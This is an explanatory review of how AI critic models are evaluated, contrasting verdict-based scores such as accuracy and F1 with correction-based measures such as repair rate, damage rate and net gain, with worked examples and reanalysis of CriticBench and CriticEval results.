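# Judging AI critics by their verdicts or by the corrections they produce

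## Critics, verdicts and corrections

In research on large language models, a critic is a model that reads an answer to a task, judges whether the answer is right, and writes feedback on what to fix. The answer may come from another model or from the critic itself. Researchers are interested in critics largely because models work on mathematics, code and long chains of decisions that people find hard to check, and a critic could do part of the checking. This supervision problem is usually called "scalable oversight", and *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents critics as a tool for it.

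Researchers score a critic in two ways. They count how often it correctly judges an answer right or wrong, or they give its feedback to the model that wrote the answer and count how many wrong answers become right and how many right ones become wrong.

### The loop of answer, critique and revision

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of an answer in need of a critic. The task is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that the whole number n leaves remainder 2 on division by 7. The model wrote n as 7k+2, replaced the three factors by 4, 6 and 8, and multiplied them to get 192. These steps are correct, but the model then gave the remainder of 192 as 1. The right answer is 3, since 192 is 27 × 7 + 3.

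The solver is the model that writes the answer and later revises it. A good critic would return a verdict (the answer is wrong) and a critique that locates the fault in the last division and tells the solver to redo it. The solver then writes a new answer after reading the problem, its first answer and the critique. A critic could also reach the correct verdict but give useless advice, such as objecting to the factor 8, which is fine. A solver can sometimes correct its answer without specific advice. In the example from Kumar and colleagues, the model received only a standing instruction that there might be an error. On its second attempt, it reduced 8 to 1 before multiplying, got 24, and arrived at 3.

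The critic and the solver are often the same model. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as generator, critic and corrector, changing only the prompt. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar arrangement on formal specifications, which are word problems translated into a formal language so that a logic or planning program can solve them. The model looks for errors in the translation in one call and rewrites it in a second.

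In other work the critic is a separate general-purpose model. In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) asked 17 models to critique a fixed set of answers from the LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT families. The critic also writes the corrected answer, so its correction score depends partly on how well it can do the task itself.

A model can also be trained specifically as a critic. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write feedback on programs and left the solver unchanged. Xi and colleagues did the same for mathematics.

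### Scoring the verdict

Suppose a critic reads 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Verdict: wrong | Verdict: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer is right | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. The critic correctly judges 15 wrong answers and 70 right ones out of 100, so its accuracy is 85%. The 10 right answers that it calls wrong are false alarms. The other measures need a "positive" class, meaning what the critic is supposed to find, which is usually the wrong answers. Precision is the share of "wrong" verdicts that are correct, 15 of 25 or 60%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic catches, 15 of 20 or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its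 two inputs, so excellent precision cannot make up for very poor recall.

F1 is popular because accuracy can give a high score to a critic that always gives the more common verdict. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a critic that approves them all has an accuracy of 80% but catches no errors, so its F1 is zero. Lin and colleagues chose F1 partly for this reason, and one of their results shows how the two measures differ even on a fairly balanced set. About 52% of their answers were wrong, but under one of the prompts Vicuna-13b, an early open chat model, called only 4.8% of all the answers wrong. Even if all those objections had been correct, its accuracy would have been about 53% and its F1 at most 17%. The F1 they recorded was about 12%.

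The remedy works only if the positive class is the rarer one. On a hard benchmark where 90 of 100 answers are wrong, a critic that marks every answer wrong has a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 95%, even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. One way to avoid this is to use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Xie and colleagues report all three figures, and the choice between them matters a good deal. Before training, their critic had an F1 of 88% for one class and 34% for the other, with an average of 61%.

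Some critics return a number, such as the probability that an answer is wrong. Researchers often evaluate these critics with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher "wrong" score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. It doesn't depend on the cut-off used to turn scores into verdicts.

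### Scoring the correction

The second table compares the same answers before and after revision, and doesn't include verdicts. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison and sorts every answer into one of four outcomes. In the second table, only 10 answers in 100 start out right.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 6 | 4 | 10 |
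| Wrong before | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right, here 27 of 90, or 30%. The damage rate is the share of initially right answers that end up wrong, here 4 of 10, or 40%. Dividing the same two counts by all 100 answers gives a repair share of 27% and a damage share of 4%. Net gain is accuracy after revision minus accuracy before, here 33% minus 10%, or 23 percentage points, and always equals repair share minus damage share.

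If 10 of 100 answers are right to begin with and correction spoils four of them, the damage rate is 40% and the damage share is 4%. The damage share is the damage rate multiplied by the fraction of answers that were right to begin with, which here is a tenth.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to revise its own answers to the 1,319 grade-school word problems in the GSM8K test set. The model had 230 right at first. Revision spoiled 44 of them and repaired 381 wrong answers, for a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. The damage share, 3.3% of all problems, looks negligible, but the damage rate was 19.1% of the answers that were right at first. The starting accuracy of 17.4% is oddly low, since Yang and colleagues recorded 71.0% for an earlier Llama model of the same size on the same benchmark. Zhang's prompting or answer extraction probably lowered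 the initial score, in which case some of the repairs are answers the model could have given on its first attempt.

Repair rate and repair share can differ widely when most answers start out right. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, reanalyzes other researchers' published results for GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems, of which it first solved 191. A procedure that revised only the wrong answers brought the total to 195. It repaired four of the nine wrong answers, a repair rate of 44%, but those four were only 2% of all the problems, which is the repair share. Reitich also shows that totals alone reveal little about repairs. When GPT-4 revised without being told which answers were wrong, its score fell from 191 to 183. That drop could reflect anything from no repairs and 8 spoiled answers to 9 repairs and 17 spoiled answers, so the repair rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%. Determining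 it requires a record of each answer before and after revision.

Readers of this literature have to check the denominator every time, because there is no agreed vocabulary and the word "rate" is no guide.

| Work | Names in the work | Denominator | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Critique Score; Confidence Level | initially wrong; initially right | repair rate; 100% minus damage rate |
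| Zhang | RecoveryRate; HarmRate | initially wrong; initially right | repair rate; damage rate |
| Reitich | correction rate; corruption rate | initially wrong; initially right | repair rate; damage rate |
| Vaccarino and colleagues | regression rate | initially right | damage rate |
| Bilal and colleagues | recovery rate; regression rate | all questions | repair share; damage share |
| Kumar and colleagues | Δ(i→c); Δ(c→i) | all problems | repair share; damage share |

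"Regression rate" thus has two meanings in papers that appeared within a few months of each other. Readers can also mistake the denominator because of the wording. Xie and colleagues describe their damage figure as the fraction of initially correct solutions that become incorrect, which reads like a damage rate. For one of their critics, the damage figure is 3.03%, the repair figure is 3.52%, and the solver's accuracy rises from 7.88% to 8.36%. These numbers add up only if both figures are shares of all solutions (7.88 + 3.52 − 3.03 = 8.37, equal up to rounding). So 3.03 of the 7.88 percentage points of initially correct solutions became incorrect, a damage rate of about 38%. Readers can check any table of this kind the same way, by testing whether accuracy before plus repairs minus damage equals accuracy after.

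The unit of measurement can change even within one paper. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), which studies models that correct speech-recognition output, reports repair and damage as percentages of all the words or word pieces in the reference transcripts. On that measure, correctors with and without the audio differ by at most 3 percentage points when a model corrects its own drafts. Counted by draft, the text-only corrector introduced errors into between 12.8% and 31.9% of the error-free drafts.

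### Open loop and closed loop

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) brought the terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" from control theory to critic benchmarks. An open-loop evaluation scores the critic's output directly, against a known truth or a grader's opinion. Verdict accuracy, F1 and AUROC are measures of this kind. A closed-loop evaluation uses the critique to produce a revised answer and scores that answer, with measures such as repair, damage and net gain.

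Reitich points out that the two tables above hold different kinds of information, although they look alike. The correction table records whether an answer is right before and after revision. The verdict table records whether the answer is right and what the critic called it. A false alarm does not always spoil a correct answer, because the solver may ignore it, and an error the critic catches does not always get repaired.

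Closed-loop scores also include whatever the solver would have achieved without the critic. The usual control is a plain retry, a second attempt with no critique. *Seq@K* (2026) includes a version of this control on tasks with a list of marking criteria, and reports the share of initially failed criteria that each solver later met in its best attempt. Opus 4.7 repaired 37.2% of them in independent attempts without feedback, but only 26.0% with a critic that could not see the criteria. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 30.8% to 42.0% with such a critic. Each solver had only 30 tasks, so gaps of this size are uncertain. Still, about a third of the failures were repaired without any criticism, and quoting a repair rate without that baseline would attribute those repairs to the critic. A critic that could see the criteria brought Opus 4.7 to 77.1%, though some of that gain surely came from knowing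 the marking scheme.

### What depends on the scores

People use these scores to choose critics. Lin and colleagues compare models as critics by F1, and a developer looking for a critic might reasonably start from a list like theirs. The scores also serve as training signals. Xie and colleagues rewarded their critic when the revised program passed its tests, while Xi and colleagues used one reward for a correct verdict and another for a correct revision. Training pushes a critic towards whatever earns the reward, so a flaw in the score carries over into the critic's behaviour.

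Zhang's results bear on whether to run a revision step at all. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Each model revised its own answers without outside evidence, so the figure describes self-correction and may not apply to a strong separate critic.

There are reasons to expect good verdicts and good corrections to go together. In the experiments of Vaccarino and colleagues, review by the model itself spoiled 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct, which they attributed to its false alarms. When they replaced the reviewer with fixed, rule-based checks, the figure dropped to 1.3%. However, their system also rejected any rewrite that failed to reduce the number of detected faults, so better fault-finding cannot explain the whole improvement. There are also reasons for doubt, because a critic can be right about an answer but wrong about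 how to fix it, and a solver can recover by luck or by its own skill. The experiments of 2024 to 2026 make it possible to examine how far the two kinds of score agree in practice, and what each one rewards when they disagree.

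## How two critics with equal accuracy can have unequal effects

A simple model links verdict accuracy to net gain. It assumes that the solver revises every answer the critic calls wrong, or "flags", and leaves all the others alone. Five quantities then determine both scores:

- w is the share of answers that are wrong before revision.
- s is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags (its recall).
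- f is the share of right answers that the critic flags (its false-alarm rate).
- g is the chance that the solver fixes a wrong answer after a flag.
- b is the chance that the solver spoils a right answer after a flag.

### The two formulas

Every answer belongs to one of four groups.

| Group | Share of all answers | Verdict | Expected change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, flagged | ws | correct | +wsg |
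| Wrong, not flagged | w(1 − s) | incorrect | 0 |
| Right, flagged | (1 − w)f | incorrect | −(1 − w)fb |
| Right, not flagged | (1 − w)(1 − f) | correct | 0 |

The two groups with correct verdicts add up to the verdict accuracy, and the last column adds up to the net gain:

verdict accuracy = ws + (1 − w)(1 − f)

net gain = wsg − (1 − w)fb

A repair needs both a flag (probability s) and a successful fix (probability g), so the repair rate is sg. Damage needs both a false flag (probability f) and a harmful revision (probability b), so the damage rate is fb. Accuracy doesn't depend on g or b, but net gain does, so a benchmark that collects verdicts and never runs a revision cannot determine net gain.

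Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) published the second formula in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, using different symbols for the same five quantities. They used it to analyse a checker that compares chemical claims with reference databases and gives the solver the correct value when a claim fails. Before checking, 22% of the molecular formulas in their test were wrong. The checker caught 82% of these errors, and the solver fixed 97% of those. If damage is negligible, the share still wrong should be 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%, and they observed 4%.

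Other published decompositions merge flagging and fixing into one rate. Yang and colleagues showed in 2024 that accuracy after revision is a weighted average of two rates: the share of right answers that stay right and the share of wrong answers that become right. The weights are the initial shares of right and wrong answers. Reitich derives the equivalent formula for net gain and credits Aofan Liu and Jingxiang Meng with reaching it independently in 2026. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents. The merged rates show what happened to the answers but not why. A repair rate of 20% could come from a critic that flags half the errors and a solver that fixes 40% of those, a pair that needs better detection. The same rate could also come from a critic that flags every error and a solver that fixes 20% of them, which calls for better advice or a better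 solver.

### A worked example

Suppose a solver gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Critic A flags half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Critic B flags 90% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. Critic C flags half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. But C diagnoses errors well, so the solver fixes 80% of the wrong answers that C flags, compared with 40% of those flagged by A or B.

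| | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 100 | 180 | 100 | 0 |
| Right answers flagged | 40 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Verdict accuracy | 86% | 86% | 82% | 80% |
| Chance of a fix (g) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | – |
| Net gain if b = 0.5 | +20 | +12 | +40 | 0 |
| Net gain if b = 0.2 | +32 | +48 | +64 | 0 |

B catches 80 more errors than A but also raises 80 more false alarms. Accuracy weights missed errors and false alarms equally, so the two critics score the same. With B's 80 extra catches, the solver repairs 32 more answers. If the solver spoils half of the right answers that a critic flags, B's extra false alarms lead it to spoil 40 more, and B ends up 8 answers behind A. If it spoils only a fifth of them, it spoils 16 more, and B ends up 16 ahead. The verdicts are identical in the two cases, so a developer could not tell from them which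 critic to use.

C has the least accurate verdicts of the three but the largest gain. Its accuracy is 82%, only two points higher than that of a critic that approves everything, yet C adds 64 right answers when b is 0.2 and the other critic adds none. Xie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Their simulated solver was right 10% of the time at first and produced a series of attempts, from which a judge of varying skill picked one. With strong feedback, each revision repaired 30% of wrong answers and preserved 90% of right ones. A weak judge with this feedback outperformed a better judge choosing among independent attempts.

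Tanveer (2026) ran an experiment close to this example in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Different critics then reviewed the same 100 solutions. As in the example, the solver revised only the answers the critic rejected.

| | Reviewing its own answers | gpt-oss-20b as critic |
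|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 48) | 41 | 27 |
| Right answers flagged (of 52) | 18 | 1 |
| Verdict accuracy | 75% | 78% |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Net gain | +6 | +12 |

The two critics differ by 3 points in verdict accuracy, but one has twice the net gain of the other. Tanveer attributes the difference mainly to false alarms, which the counts only partly support. Self-review raised 18 false alarms, but only 3 led the solver to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and it returned the other 15 unchanged. The lower repair rate reduced self-review's gain more. The solver fixed 9 of the 41 errors that self-review flagged (22%), compared with 12 of the 27 that the other critic flagged (44%). At the other critic's fix rate, self-review would have gained about 15 answers despite its false alarms. However, the errors that only self-review flagged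 may have been harder to fix, and with 100 problems the difference between net gains of 6 and 12 could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

Tanveer's false alarms also show that b depends on the solver as much as on the critic. The solver changed its answer after three of the 18 false alarms, and all three new answers were wrong. If it had switched to a wrong answer after all 18, self-review would have lowered accuracy by 9 points. The same critic could therefore substantially reduce accuracy when paired with a solver that changes its answer more often in response to criticism.

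### The share of wrong answers in the test set

Benchmark designers often use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the mix may be quite different in use. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and A and B keep their other rates, with g at 0.4 and b at 0.5. A now flags 250 wrong answers and 25 right ones, for an expected gain of 87.5 correct answers. B flags 450 wrong answers and 75 right ones, for an expected gain of 142.5. B also has the higher verdict accuracy on this set, at 87.5% to A's 72.5%. A developer who chose B based on either score, and then used it where a fifth of the answers are wrong, would expect to gain 12 correct answers per thousand, when A would have gained 20. With these rates, B is the better critic only when more than about 24% of answers are wrong.

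A critic does harm when the share of wrong answers falls below fb/(sg + fb), the point where the net gain is zero. This break-even share is 11% for A and 17% for B. If the solver improves until only 15% of its answers are wrong and the critics stay the same, A still gains about 9 answers per thousand, while B loses about 10. Reitich expresses the condition in terms of the solver's initial accuracy. For revision to help, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95% accuracy, a damage rate above about 5% rules out any gain, even if every error is repaired.

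Results in *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, fit this pattern. When five models without extended reasoning corrected themselves, they made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. On easy questions, models start with more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

The break-even share also limits what repeated revision can achieve. Each useful round leaves fewer wrong answers for the next, so the gain shrinks until repairs and damage cancel out. Yang and colleagues derived this limit for individual questions in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). In their formula, final accuracy is the repair rate divided by the sum of the repair and damage rates. If every question had the rates of the worked example with b at 0.5, and those rates stayed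 constant from round to round, accuracy would rise from 80% toward 83% with critic B and toward 89% with A or C. C would get there in fewer rounds than A.

All of these calculations change w and hold the other rates fixed, which is often unrealistic. A test set with more wrong answers usually has harder questions, which may also be harder to judge and to fix. Reitich tested how much this matters on generated arithmetic problems with five levels of nesting, where one model revised its answers after reading another model's solution. Reitich estimated the repair and damage rates on some problems and used them to predict accuracy on sets with a different mix of levels. Predictions from a single pair of rates were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, and using separate rates for each level cut the error to 3.8 points.

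Publishing s and f separately helps in part, because anyone can then recompute verdict accuracy for a different mix of right and wrong answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports recall and the share of right answers preserved alongside overall accuracy, and finds that overall accuracy is unhelpful for predicting whether self-correction will work. A developer would still need g and b, measured on answers like those the critic will judge in use.

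### When a flag is worth raising

The two scores also call for different decisions about a single answer. Suppose a critic assigns probability q to an answer being wrong, and its probabilities are well calibrated, so about 30% of the answers it rates at 30% are wrong. Flagging the answer is then correct with probability q, and approving it is correct with probability 1 − q, so the critic maximises verdict accuracy by flagging whenever q is above 1/2.

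For net gain, approval changes nothing. A flag adds a right answer with probability qg and removes one with probability (1 − q)b. The flag is worth raising when qg is greater than (1 − q)b, which rearranges to

q > b/(g + b).

If the solver spoils 10% of flagged right answers (b) and fixes 30% of flagged wrong ones (g), the threshold b/(b + g) is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The critic should then flag many answers that are probably right, because a needless revision does little harm. If the solver spoils 60% and fixes 10%, the threshold is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and the critic should let many answers pass that are probably wrong. The threshold that maximizes verdict accuracy is 0.5, which matches b/(b + g) only when b equals g. A critic tuned for verdict accuracy therefore flags too rarely when b is smaller than g and too often when b is larger, and using verdict accuracy as a training reward would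 produce the same errors.

This also explains the reversal between A and B. Exactly half of B's 160 extra flags are on wrong answers, so these flags don't change verdict accuracy. With g at 0.4, their 50% success rate is below the threshold of 0.56 when b is 0.5, but above the threshold of 0.33 when b is 0.2.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) derives the same threshold for a batch of flags, with the flags' precision in place of q. The experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, which got 367 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions right. A detector based mainly on the equations in each solution flagged 473 wrong answers and 67 right ones, and the model tried those questions again with a diagnosis of the supposed error. It fixed 58 of the 473 wrong answers (12.3%) and spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones (74.6%). At those rates, at least 85.9% of the flags had to be correct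 for the retries to raise the score. In fact 87.6% were correct, and the net gain was 8 questions, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Verdict accuracy would have been a poor guide here. The detector's verdicts were only 59% accurate, because it missed half of the wrong answers. Flagging all 1,319 answers would have raised accuracy to 72%, because 952 of them were wrong. But if the fix and spoil rates had stayed the same, revising every answer would have spoiled more than 40% of the model's right answers, about 157 in all.

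A batch of flags can pass Hegde's test even if some of them are not worthwhile. With b at 0.5, 60% of critic B's flags are correct, which is above the 56% threshold, and B produces a gain. The comparison with A shows that B would produce a larger gain if it withdrew its least certain flags. To get that larger gain, a critic needs to apply the threshold to each answer.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, built a system that does something close to this for questions about financial reports. They break each answer into the facts it must get right and train a predictor to estimate what share of them a draft has missed. The system allows an edit only if the estimate is at least the damage rate divided by the sum of the repair and damage rates, both measured beforehand on other questions. Across three models and three benchmarks, it recovered 14.6% of missed facts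 and damaged 2.1% of correct ones, while a generic instruction to check and revise recovered 8.1% and damaged 6.7%. The threshold accounts for only part of the improvement. The system also points the model to the relevant evidence and restricts what it may change, and when Guo and colleagues removed parts of the system in two of the nine settings, they found that these two features contributed most of the gain.

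A developer can also shift the threshold by accident. Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B to reconsider its GSM8K answers, first by repeating the question. The model repaired 44.9% of its wrong answers and changed 8.3% of its right ones to wrong ones. A prompt that told it to look for errors raised the repair rate slightly, to 47.9%, but nearly tripled the damage rate, to 22.3%. The model had started at 71.0% accuracy, so the first prompt raised accuracy by 7 points and the second would have lowered it by about 2. If most of the model's initial answers had been wrong, the second prompt would have done much better than it did here.

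### Where the model is too simple

Solvers sometimes change answers that were not flagged, especially when one model checks and rewrites in a single pass. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, so at least about two thirds of the corrections were to errors it had not detected. Models can also spoil right answers without a false alarm. In the MatSciBench results, wrongly identifying a problem accounted for 69.6% of the spoiled answers, and the remaining 30% or so had other causes.

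The formula can account for rewrites of unflagged answers with two more terms, one for wrong answers repaired and one for right answers spoiled. The second can be large because most right answers are unflagged. Critic A leaves 760 right answers unflagged, so if the solver rewrites them and spoils only 2%, it loses about 15, most of the 20 that A gained when b was 0.5. A system can avoid this loss by returning the original text whenever the critic approves, as Tanveer's did.

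Treating g as a fixed number is a more serious simplification, because it depends on what the critique contains. In Polat and colleagues' experiments, the solver fixed between 80% and 97% of flagged errors, depending on the type of claim, when the critique gave it the correct database value. For one type, the formation energy of a compound, the checker caught only 19% of errors, so they added a second detector that flags a value when repeated samples disagree. Detection rose to about 94%, but the error rate stayed flat or got slightly worse. The new detector could only flag a value as unreliable, and the solver, which had never learned the right value, often replaced one wrong number with another. Recall alone would have made the detector look very successful, even though it didn't reduce errors and flagged nearly all of one model's correct answers.

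When the critique does not supply the answer, g is usually much lower than in Polat's experiments. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied self-correction and debates between models on mathematics and science questions. Across the 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method it analysed, between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong after the change. Even knowing for certain which answers are wrong may not help much. In a test in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) where an oracle guided the revision, two of the five models repaired only about 17% of their wrong answers, while a random new guess would have repaired 33%.

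More specific feedback can even lower g if the feedback is wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* gave models hints about where their errors were, based on the models' own attempts to locate them. The hints reduced the correction rate from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for the Claude model. A critic that said only "this is wrong" might have led to more corrections.

The model also assumes that every flagged error is equally easy to fix, whichever critic flags it. Hegde notes that a better detector would catch kinds of error that the current one misses, which may have a different repair rate. In the worked example, the 80 extra errors that B catches could be subtle. Suppose b is 0.2 and the solver fixes 40% of the errors that A also catches but only 20% of the extra ones. B's gain then drops from 48 to 32, the same as A's.

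## CriticBench and CriticEval: do accurate verdicts go with useful critiques?

CriticBench and CriticEval, two benchmarks from 2024, provide the best early evidence that accurate verdicts go with useful critiques. CriticBench compares verdicts with corrections across many models, and CriticEval grades the text of the critiques. The models they tested are long out of date, but the results remain useful because few later studies cover as many critics. But a later human audit of one model's critiques found that correct verdicts often came with poor explanations.

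### Verdicts and corrections across models

CriticBench contains 3,825 answers to questions from 15 existing datasets. The questions cover mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, programming and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Lin and colleagues collected the answers from eight models and labelled each one right or wrong. They checked the final answers by automatic matching, used GPT-4 to judge the answers as well, and had people settle the disagreements. They could label an answer wrong for bad reasoning even if it ended on the correct option.

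Fifteen of the 17 models then took three tests. They answered the questions themselves (generation), judged the fixed set of answers (critique), and revised those answers after reading their own critiques (correction). The other two models, which were trained as critics, gave only verdicts. Generation and correction scores are accuracy, and the critique score is F1 with wrong answers as the positive class.

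The table shows some of the results, in percent, from prompts that included a few worked examples. In the last column, models revised only the answers that were actually wrong.

| Model | Generation | Verdict F1 | Correction | Correction with perfect verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.4 | 64.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 61.2 |
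| LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 51.5 | 59.9 | 44.8 | 55.7 |
| Mistral-7b | 47.4 | 55.7 | 42.6 | 53.2 |
| Phi-2 | 45.2 | 25.8 | 45.4 | 51.2 |
| Random verdicts, no revision | – | 50.8 | 48.4 | 48.4 |

Lin and colleagues summarise their results as a linear relationship between generation, critique and correction. In their detailed analysis, however, they find a clear linear trend between generation and critique but describe the one between generation and correction as not prominent. They also note that a model which recognises an error may be unable to fix it.

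Across the 15 models, verdict F1 has a correlation of about 0.75 with correction accuracy, but much of this comes from GPT-4, which was far ahead on every test. Without GPT-4, the correlation drops to 0.42, which is weaker support for choosing critics by their verdicts. Generation accuracy predicts correction accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.87 that hardly changes when GPT-4 is left out. With generation accuracy held constant, the correlation between verdict F1 and correction accuracy is only about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

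The design makes this result likely, because each model wrote its own corrections and could reach a right answer even if its critique didn't help. CriticBench therefore can't separate good criticism from good problem-solving.

F1 is also a weak measure of judgement on this set. A critic that marked every answer wrong would score 68%, higher than any of the 15 models except GPT-4.

A model's verdict score can be a poor guide to how well it corrects answers. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70b-chat had the same F1, but correction raised accuracy by 2.9 points with GPT-3.5 and lowered it by 3.5 points with LLaMA. Mistral-7b had more than twice the F1 of Phi-2 but ended up with fewer right answers. Phi-2 must have missed most of the errors, so it probably left more answers unchanged. That was a good policy here, because a model that returned every answer unchanged would have scored 48.4%, higher than 11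 of the 15 models scored after revising.

The mismatch was larger on some types of task. In programming, Vicuna-33b had the fourth-best F1 of the 15 models, at 65%, but its corrections reduced accuracy from 37% to 22%. LLaMA-2-13b had an F1 of only 20%, but its corrections raised accuracy slightly. Skill at solving problems did not guarantee good corrections either. GPT-3.5 solved 90% of the algorithmic tasks on its own, but when it revised other models' answers to them, accuracy fell from 66% to 58%.

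The test with perfect verdicts measures how well models fix wrong answers, separately from how well they detect them. Every wrong answer gets a flag and no right answer does, so the formula for net gain reduces to the share of wrong answers multiplied by the chance of a fix. The gains ranged from 2.5 points for LLaMA-2-13b to 26.4 points for GPT-4. Since 51.6% of the answers were wrong, these gains correspond to repair rates of about 5% and 51%, a tenfold difference between models with identical verdict quality.

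Even with perfect verdicts, revision sometimes did worse than answering from scratch. The instruction-tuned version of Mixtral scored 56.4% in this test, even though it kept every answer that was already right, compared with 60.0% when it answered the questions from scratch. Lin and colleagues think the wrong answers misled the models that were revising them.

### Grading the text of a critique

A verdict score doesn't measure the explanation, which is the part a solver needs. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores the explanation directly on nine tasks, including translation, summarising, chat, mathematics and programming. GPT-4 compares each critique with a reference critique of the same answer and scores it from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8.

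GPT-4 also drafted the references, and human annotators checked and revised them. For mathematics and programming, GPT-4 drafted with access to the correct solution. Lan and colleagues told the annotators to remove any direct mention of that solution.

In one of their examples, a user asked for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and a model replied with a long, repetitive list of vegetables. The critique being evaluated said in one sentence that the recipe was missing. GPT-4 gave this critique an 8 without a reference critique and a 2 with one. The reference explained what koldskål is and pointed out the repetition and the lack of instructions. Verdict matching would give both critiques full marks. A solver may not need the longer one, though, since a model that knows the dish might write a good recipe after reading only the shorter one.

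In a wider check, GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.66 when it used the references and 0.47 when it didn't. The average for human raters was 0.79, so the text scores are reasonable but far from exact.

A critic can also judge answers more accurately than another but write lower-scoring critiques. When Lan and colleagues had people do the benchmark, their quality ratings for the answers were a little more accurate than GPT-4's (a correlation of 0.68 with the agreed ratings, against 0.64), but their critiques scored an average of 5.6, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4's. The human critiques had fewer mistakes but left out more problems and suggestions. Some of GPT-4's lead may be due to the setup, because GPT-4 graded its own critiques against references it had drafted.

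### Two solvers and three sources of critiques

Lan and colleagues then tested whether critiques with higher text scores led to better revisions. They gave two solvers, InternLM2-20B and Llama2-70B, critiques from three sources on the same answers. These were the results for mathematics and programming, where they could check the revised answers automatically:

| Source of the critiques | Critique score | InternLM2-20B, right after revision | Llama2-70B, right after revision |
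|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2.24 | 7.15% | 5.33% |
| InternLM2-20B | 7.53 | 10.33% | 12.47% |
| Human-revised references | 8.00 | 50.50% | 42.34% |

Both solvers did better with higher-scoring critiques. On the other five tasks, GPT-4 graded the revisions, and those based on higher-scoring critiques again did better. Lan and colleagues conclude that their scores reflect how useful a critique is.

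The sizes of the steps are odd, though. For InternLM2-20B, an increase of more than five points in critique score goes with 3 extra percentage points of right answers, and the last half point goes with another 40. If these figures were correct, the score would be almost useless for telling poor critiques from good ones near the top of the scale.

The 7.53 is probably a copying error. In the task-by-task results, InternLM2-20B's critiques average 5.01 on these four tasks, and 7.53 is the average for GPT-4. With 5.01 instead, the two steps in critique score are nearly equal, at 2.8 and 3.0 points, while the steps in correction are still 3 and 40 percentage points.

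A second discrepancy matters more for the conclusion. With the human-revised critiques, Llama2-70B scored 42.34% in the summary results but 6.67% in the task-by-task results, and it scored 8.33% on a separate development set. If the 6.67% figure is right, Llama2-70B did worse with the best critiques than with InternLM2-20B's, and the claimed order holds for only one solver.

Three data points per solver are weak evidence in any case. If the source of the critiques made no difference, the three results would still fall in the predicted order one time in six. The second solver was given the same critiques of the same answers, so it isn't an independent check. For InternLM2-20B, the two machine-written sources differ by 3 percentage points, or about six answers on a test of at most 200 problems, which chance could easily explain. Lan and colleagues set the references' score to 8.00 by definition,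 so it isn't a measurement.

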